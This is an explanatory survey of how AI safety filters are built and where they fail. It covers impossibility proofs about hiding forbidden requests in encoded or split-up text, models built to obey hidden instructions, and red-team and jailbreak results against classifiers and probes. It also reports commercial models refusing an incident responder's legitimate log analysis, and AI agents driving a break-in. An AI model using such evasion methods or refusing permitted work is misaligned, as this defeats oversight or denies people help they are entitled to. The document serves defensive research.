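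Suppose a company forbids its model to reveal a secret bread recipe but lets it discuss the weather. Some reversible rule turns the recipe into the sentence "It will rain tomorrow." If the user might know that rule, the sentence might be the encoded recipe, so the filter has to block it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer. A filter that consistently blocks any answer that might encode a forbidden one must therefore block everything, unless nothing is forbidden, in which case it allows everything.

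The proof is valid, but four words can't hold a whole recipe. The rule in this example therefore has to supply the missing details, so a user who has the rule already has the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that attackers usually wouldn't know which answers the filter permits, and would need a general rule that works for any text, such as encryption. A filter could refuse encrypted text because it normally doesn't look like ordinary language, although other methods can hide a message in text that looks normal.

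The argument also applies only to filters that judge the answer without considering the user's input, as Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) note in *Position*, the published version of the paper. It doesn't prove that input filtering is impossible. If the user has to explain the rewriting rule in the prompt, a filter may be able to detect the explanation.

### Building a forbidden whole from permitted pieces

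Their third argument is about composition. A forbidden text *w* can consist of permitted pieces *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, joined according to some structure *S*:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

A filter that checks each piece separately never receives *S*, and it may never receive the other pieces either. This is the general form of decomposition, and it works against both syntactic and semantic rules. Isaac Asimov used the idea in one of his robot novels, where several robots together poison a person by each performing a step that seems innocent.

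Decomposition is dangerous only when the user knows enough to plan the pieces and join them but not enough to do without the model's help. The argument, taken to its extreme, implies that no useful filter is safe, because any text can be requested letter by letter and a model that couldn't produce letters would be useless. But a user who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already knows the text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case.

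They also show that an output filter can't stop all information from getting through, even if it allows only two different answers. Each answer can carry one bit, the information in a yes or no. At 8 bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 answers. The result assumes that the model follows the user's instructions exactly and that no input filter detects them.

### Prompts that a fast filter can't tell apart

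*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem closer to input filtering. It proves that a fast filter can't always protect a slower and more capable model.

The proof depends on computational indistinguishability. Two sources of text are computationally indistinguishable if no program with limited computing time can identify which source a text came from much better than by guessing. The texts may still differ, and a program with more time might find the difference.

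For a filter, this means that recall can hardly exceed the false positive rate. If one source produces harmful prompts and the other harmless ones, every filter within the time limit satisfies

|recall − false positive rate| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is a small number. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and an *ε* of 0.01%, the filter catches at most 0.11% of the harmful prompts. Flagging prompts at random would do almost as well.

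According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some language model that follows harmful prompts from a second source, and no filter that is much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. On almost all the harmless prompts, this model behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

The proof relies on the fact that writing a prompt involves many choices that barely affect its meaning, such as which of two synonyms to use. Ball and colleagues represent harmless users by a program that makes these choices at random. They then replace the random choices with a scrambled message that no fast program can distinguish from random numbers, and define a model that recovers the message, unscrambles it and follows it. If a fast filter could detect these prompts, it could also distinguish the scrambled message from random numbers, which the cryptographic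 assumption rules out.

The theorem needs all of the following assumptions:

- Harmless prompts vary a great deal. If users sent only a few standard prompts, the filter could allow those and block everything else.
- The filter has to let nearly all harmless prompts through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a long series of steps to solve, even with many computers working at once. The proof uses a puzzle based on repeated squaring in a special kind of arithmetic. Cryptographers believe that it has no shortcut on ordinary computers, but nobody has proved it, and a large quantum computer could break it.
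- The filter is much faster than the model, so the model can solve the puzzle and the filter can't.
- The filter can't examine the model's internals while it screens prompts, although its developers may have tested the model beforehand.
- The model actually recovers hidden messages and obeys them.

The theorem requires a large difference in speed between the filter and the model. If the puzzle takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters limited to fewer than about *t*^*c* consecutive steps, where *c* is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If *c* were 0.5, a puzzle of a million steps would defeat filters limited to about a thousand. A guard model a twentieth the size of the model it protects doesn't necessarily fall within that limit. The number of consecutive steps matters more than size, because working on parts of the puzzle in parallel doesn't solve it faster. The gap may therefore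 be widest between a guard that gives an immediate verdict and a model that reasons at length before it answers.

Two other versions of the theorem apply even to filters with more computing power than the model. In one, the model shares a secret key with the malicious user, and in the other, it has a public key that anyone can use to send it hidden instructions. Both require a model built to cooperate with attackers, so they are more relevant to sabotaged models than to ordinary misuse.

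Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main theorem may seem contrived. They reply that a filter imposed from outside, for example by a regulator, has to work whatever model lies behind it, and that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw once regarded as theoretical. These are good reasons not to rely on a fast filter to protect an unknown model. They apply less strongly to a company that filters prompts for its own model, because the company can study how the model handles disguised instructions and train it to refuse them.

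### Filtering the answers instead

An output filter has more information than an input filter because it can read the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that this doesn't always help. For any model whose answers vary enough, they construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's answers are harmful according to that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

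The result depends on harm that takes far more computation to recognise than the filter can use. For Ball and colleagues, the outside world eventually reveals the harm. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. The plan's effects might become clear only after a company had followed it.

They also point out that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an answer that openly gives dangerous instructions. It applies when the recipient can get something harmful out of an answer, by decoding it or carrying it out, and the filter can't.

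### What the proofs leave open

These results concern either the worst possible text or the existence of some model, so they don't give the share of harmful requests that a particular filter misses. Amer and colleagues show that undecidability alone doesn't force a filter to make frequent errors. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite set of texts covers all but, say, 0.1% of what the model produces. A filter could pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text, and would wrongly block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time, even if the rule was undecidable in general. This isn't a practical design, because someone would have to find the right verdict for every text in the set.

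A low average error isn't enough when attackers choose their own texts. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit on the expected damage per use:

expected damage ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*

Here *α* is the share of uses that come from attackers, *σ* is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and *λ* is the least damage such an answer does. If a service has a million uses, one in 10,000 of them comes from an attacker, and *σ* is 5%, attackers can expect to get five forbidden answers. This number doesn't depend on how rarely the filter makes mistakes with ordinary users.

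No theorem gives *σ* for a real filter. Developers have to estimate it by trying to defeat the filter and recording how much effort it takes. The theorems also don't measure how much an evasion lowers the quality of the answer. Ball and colleagues define the model in their main theorem so that it follows a hidden request as well as a plain one. A real model may make mistakes when it has to decode a request before answering it.

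An imperfect filter can therefore still be useful. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no algorithm can always decide whether a program is a virus, yet antivirus software still stops many viruses. An input filter may likewise stop careless users, slow down determined ones and give the company time to notice a pattern. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage a single successful request could do, which is much greater for a biological weapon than for an offensive poem.

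Experiments can't easily confirm that errors are unavoidable. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that the rate of harmful answers fell as their filters used more computation, but levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining answers counted as harmful may have been harmless.

### What the researchers recommend

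Glukhov and colleagues argue that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem rather than rely on better classifiers alone. One of their proposals is to allow only answers built from approved templates, with blanks for details such as names and dates. Developers could check every template in advance, but the model would lose most of its usefulness. If the inputs also came from a fixed list, a lookup table could replace the model.

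Their other proposal is access control, which gives every user, tool and file a level of trust. A tool accepts instructions only from sources at least as trusted as the tool itself, so an instruction planted in an untrusted document can't operate a trusted tool, even if every filter misses it. This limits what an attacker can make a system do, but it doesn't stop a user from reading a harmful answer.

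Amer and colleagues also recommend controlling actions where possible. No filter can always tell from a program's code whether it will delete a file, but a monitor that can observe and stop every action can block every deletion. This works only if the developer can list the forbidden actions, so it doesn't help when the harm lies in the text itself. For rules about meaning, they recommend stating an acceptable error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it assumes. They also warn that extra blocking isn't automatically safe, since a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy.

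In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of their paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) draw the more demanding conclusion that a filter needs computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its internals, and that outside auditors should have that access too. The proofs support this as a requirement for security against every possible attack on every possible model. They don't show that a filter with those resources would succeed, or that one with fewer resources isn't worth having.

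Activation probes can avoid part of the problem because they read numbers that the protected model has already computed. If the model has to unscramble a request before following it, a probe may be able to detect the unscrambled request without having to decode it separately. Neither group's theorems rule this out, since both concern filters that work outside the model. But Glukhov and colleagues doubt that such methods can offer guarantees, because a probe is a trained classifier that can make mistakes.

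### Three kinds of limit

A filter can fail because it lacks information, because it lacks computing power, or because its developers trained or designed it badly. Each cause has a different remedy, and most failures on long, role-played or divided requests have more than one cause.

When a harmful user and an honest one send the same text, an input filter has to treat them alike, however powerful it is. Telling them apart requires more information, such as who the users are, what else they have asked or what the model answered.

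A filter lacks the computing power it needs when the evidence is in the text but takes too long to extract, as in the theorems of Ball and colleagues. Undecidable rules are the extreme case, in which no amount of time is enough for every text. If a filter has enough computing power to find the evidence but still misses it, the fault lies in its training or design.

| Failure | Missing information | Limited computation | Weak training or design |
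|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | None, if the filter receives the whole text | Checking every piece of a long text can cost more than one check | Averaging over the text, cutting it short or training only on short examples |
| Framing | Whether the user's claimed purpose is true | Working out what answer a disguised request would produce | Treating the style of fiction as a sign of safety or of harm |
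| Decomposition | Steps sent from unlinked accounts or to other companies' models | Rereading long histories and comparing many accounts | Judging each message alone when the earlier ones are available |

Dilution is mostly a fault of training and design. Kramár and colleagues nearly eliminated it in their probes, either by training on long text or by changing the pooling rule. Training on long text didn't increase the probe's computation per token.

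Training on better examples can teach a filter to find a harmful request framed as part of a story, but no training can teach it to tell whether a user's claimed purpose is true, because the input doesn't contain that information.

Decomposition is the hardest of the three failures to fix. A sequential monitor can supply the missing context within one conversation, but no classifier can recover it across accounts that the company can't link. Linking the accounts wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues found that a harmful combination can be hard to recognise even when the requests are already grouped.

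## Which safeguards do better, and what do they cost?

Safeguards that use the model's answer, the user's identity or the account's history can catch harmful requests that no classifier could recognise from the prompt alone. However, they use more computing power, delay answers, reduce privacy or restrict access for honest users. The evidence is much better for some of these safeguards than for others.

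### Reading the answer with the prompt

An exchange classifier judges the model's answer together with the prompt that produced it. It needs the prompt because an answer can be unclear alone, as when "about two cups" might refer to flour or to bleach. It checks the prompt first, as an input classifier would. Then it checks the answer a few tokens at a time as the model writes, and the service can stop the answer at the first flag.

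Anthropic's earlier system, from January 2025, had one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the answer. Both learned from artificial examples based on written rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues later found that it could miss requests scattered through a longer text and disguised answers. Such tricks also made the model less capable. On hard science questions, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

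In January 2026, the same researchers published tests of four newer systems, including a rebuilt version of the old design. Testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of the questions.

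| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, old design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

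The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities, but that estimate rests on only two vulnerabilities. If the first two systems were equally secure, the exchange classifier would still do at least this much better by chance about a quarter of the time. Together, the three systems that read the whole exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. But this calculation treats every query as independent, although one tester can send thousands of similar ones. The researchers also changed the questions and the testers' rewards partway through.

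Testers also took longer to defeat the exchange classifier. They found one method that worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours, compared with four methods against the old design, which took an average of 27 hours by the testers' own estimates.

### Saving the expensive check for suspicious requests

A cascade is a cheap classifier that passes uncertain cases to a more expensive one. If the first check costs *c*₁, the second costs *c*₂ and the first forwards a share *f* of the traffic, the average cost is

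*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and forwarded about 10% of exchanges to it. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the large classifier on every exchange. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost, so making the first check cheaper would save the most money. For this reason, the final system replaced the small classifier with an activation probe.

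The probe forwards about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In the December 2025 trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, so fewer than one in 100 of the forwarded exchanges ended in a flag. The first check can therefore raise many false alarms without the system flagging many requests. If the old design still added 23% to computing costs, the final system would add less than 1%.

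The probe has to score an unfinished answer, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A dangerous answer and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of danger on that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's training error by *e* to the power of its current score. A token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe can give the beginning a low score and give a high score only once the danger appears.

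The probe and the text classifier also tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the two together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and did better than a pair of text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

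Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that worked on all eight questions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no such method exists. The paid testers had found none against the first cascade either, but experts outside the reward program found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini in 2026 uses two thresholds. It passes a request if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. The developer can move the thresholds apart to use the language model more, or closer together to save money.

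Kramár and colleagues compared the options with a weighted error rate in which false positives on ordinary traffic counted most. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04%, and their selected probe had 2.64%. A cascade that ran the probe first and sent fewer than 10% of requests on to Flash did better than Flash alone, and one version cost about a fiftieth as much. Past some point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, so the probe was more accurate than Flash on the cases where the probe's score was clear. The margins of error overlapped for most of these comparisons, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

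A cascade can't catch a harmful request that its first stage wrongly clears. If the probe forwards 60% of harmful requests written as stories to the language model, and the model catches 90% of those, the system catches 54%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Probes against text classifiers

The probe that Alfano and colleagues described in November 2026 works without a second stage. They compared it with general language models that received a written policy and scored each passage. The table shows the results for one of these, Kimi K3. The researchers had set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate dataset.

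| Test | Activation probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught in long agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful single requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single security requests flagged | 5.73% | 2.93% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better at finding the harmful part of a long session. But on single requests, all three language models in the study separated harmful from harmless more accurately than the probe when the false positive rate had to stay below 10%. The language models also flagged fewer harmless coding sessions, although they scored each session as a whole while the probe had to score every token.

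The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on more than a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 was given only the written policy. The same automated procedure labelled both the training and test data, so the probe could learn that procedure's quirks as well as its judgements. A text classifier trained on the same labels might have closed much of the gap.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against their company's model. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attempts had succeeded. The probe would have reduced that to 0.56%, counting an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. But at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe.

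A probe needs little computation, but it still uses hardware. With 64 people using the model at once, running the probe on the model's own four processors reduced output by 4.8% and lengthened the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20% because the service now used 25% more processors.

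### Filters on both sides of the model

Many tests of jailbreaks leave out the filters that a real service would have. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) tested models with one filter on the input and another on the output. It used ten published attack methods and 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

The table shows how six filters handled the plain prompts and one automated attack. Without filters, the attack got harmful answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, 98% of the time.

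| Filter | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks that passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 28% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 8% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 55% |
| GradSafe (prompts only) | 97% | 12% | 11% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 99% | 14% | 1% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack method, and that earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger. Their results only partly support this. Prompt Guard stopped most attacks, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so it blocked nearly everything. The strong results from o3 are more useful, although it flagged 14% of the harmless prompts and cost about $9,600 per million checks. The harmless prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so false positive rates would probably be lower in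 ordinary traffic.

Checking the answer helped most when the prompt was hard to interpret. When an attack presented requests as programming tasks, Llama Guard flagged 43% of the prompts sent to Mistral-7B but 74% of the answers. Only 20% of attempts passed both checks. If the two checks had failed independently, about 15% would have passed both, so some attempts were hard to detect at both stages.

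Most of these attack methods were designed to overcome a model's refusals, not to get past a filter. The test therefore shows that adding filters defeats many existing attacks, but not how well the filters would work against an attacker who knew about them.

### Training the model to judge its answer

A developer can also train the model itself to limit what it reveals, as OpenAI does with safe completions. Suppose the training reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a useful answer without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model then learns to leave out those details, and a false story about the user's job does not raise the reward.

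OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3 favoured safe-completion training, which avoids some false positives because the model can give partial help instead of refusing. But Uppaal and colleagues found that even high-level answers on risky topics were often unsafe. Grading answers one at a time also can't show whether a user will combine them.

OpenAI still uses other safeguards for its most capable models. *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity.

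### The cost of strict filters

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, flags caused a "fallback" to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. That figure includes correct flags, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also isn't comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the earlier weapons classifier flagged, because one session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, a 0.25% chance of a flag on each would affect about 5% of sessions.

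The strict filters did well in early tests. When one outside group sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, the model complied with none of them, even when the group used 30 public jailbreak techniques. Amazon researchers then found a technique that got past the safeguards, and DIGIT reported that, according to Anthropic, this led to restrictions on access to the model. Anthropic pointed out that other models could find the same software flaws, which suggests that the bypass gave little extra help in that case. The episode also shows that blocking a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence that a filter will block new ones.

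Better rules and training data can reduce false positives without new information about the user. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, mainly on everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful content and research with both good and bad uses, but it gave no miss rate. The classifier still blocked professional work in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

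Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to flag a request than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic said in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 that it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was more capable.

False positives can hinder the response to an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a break-in by autonomous AI agents at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

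The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords and other attack data never left Hugging Face's systems.

Cisco Talos used the case as an example of a "safety penalty" and said the refusal had delayed the response. Hugging Face didn't mention a delay in its July account, so it's unclear how much the refusal hindered the response. A refusal could have been a much bigger problem for a company without the hardware or skill to run a large model itself. Hugging Face also said its experience wasn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

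The attackers had no such difficulty. OpenAI later said its own models had driven the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it hadn't released. The company believes the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the attack, which implies those safeguards weren't applied to the models involved. A filter on one service can't stop someone who has another capable model with no filter, so its benefit depends partly on how much better the filtered model is than the alternatives.

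### Checking who is asking

The commands that Hugging Face needed to analyse came from an attacker, so they looked like an attack. A better classifier could have detected that the company wanted an analysis, but it couldn't have confirmed that the request came from the victim. Identity-based access supplies that information because the provider checks a person's profession or employer in advance. The provider then applies less strict filters to that person's account.

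Verifying users can lower the probability that a request is harmful before the classifier reads it. In the earlier example, one request in about 1,000 was harmful, and suspicious wording raised the probability of harm to 17%. If only one request in 100,000 from verified users were harmful, the same wording would raise it to only 0.2%. Answering would then be worthwhile if the damage from helping a harmful user were less than about 500 times the benefit of helping an honest one, compared with 5 times in the earlier example.

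Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology filters. Anthropic is also developing a separate program with the US government for using its strongest models in life-science research, and announced the first participants in *Expanding support for scientists* in August 2026. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first, then to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

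These announcements show that companies consider the approach workable, but they aren't evidence that it prevents misuse. Assessing that would require figures on how often verified users cause harm, how often criminals obtain verified accounts and how many honest applicants the programs reject.

Verification checks who opened an account, but not who is using it or why. Cisco Talos relayed a warning from Anthropic to Claude users about malware that copies saved passwords and the browser cookies that keep people logged in. A thief who has these could use a professional's account. An employee can also misuse a legitimate account, and the most skilled attackers may work for governments that can supply convincing credentials.

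The approach also favours people with recognised employers, though an independent security researcher or a scientist in a country outside the program may have an equally good reason to ask. Companies need to be verified before an emergency, because they may not have time to apply in the middle of a break-in.

### Reviewing an account over time

In account-level review, the provider keeps a record of a user's flagged requests, looks for repeated or related flags, and can restrict the account or ask a person to investigate. This can make a weak classifier more useful. If the classifier has a 30% chance of flagging each harmful request and its errors are independent, someone who sends ten harmful requests has a 97% chance of being flagged at least once.

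But honest people who use a service heavily also get flagged. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one flag. Requiring three flags before a review lowers that person's chance of being reviewed to about 1.4%, and still catches 62% of the harmful users in the example. Among a million such honest users, about 14,000 would be reviewed. Errors also cluster by subject, so many of those users would work in security or medicine.

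Sustained activity exposed the 2025 espionage campaign that broke Anthropic's rules, but only after some break-ins had succeeded. Review therefore helps more against harm that takes weeks of work than against a request whose answer is immediately dangerous.

The provider also has to keep the records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic requires all traffic to both models to be kept for 30 days. Forrester warned its readers, mostly businesses, that safety monitoring now comes close to making their data visible to governments. A shorter period would reduce that risk but make slow attacks harder to detect, and even with 30 days of records, the provider can't connect steps that a user spreads over several months.
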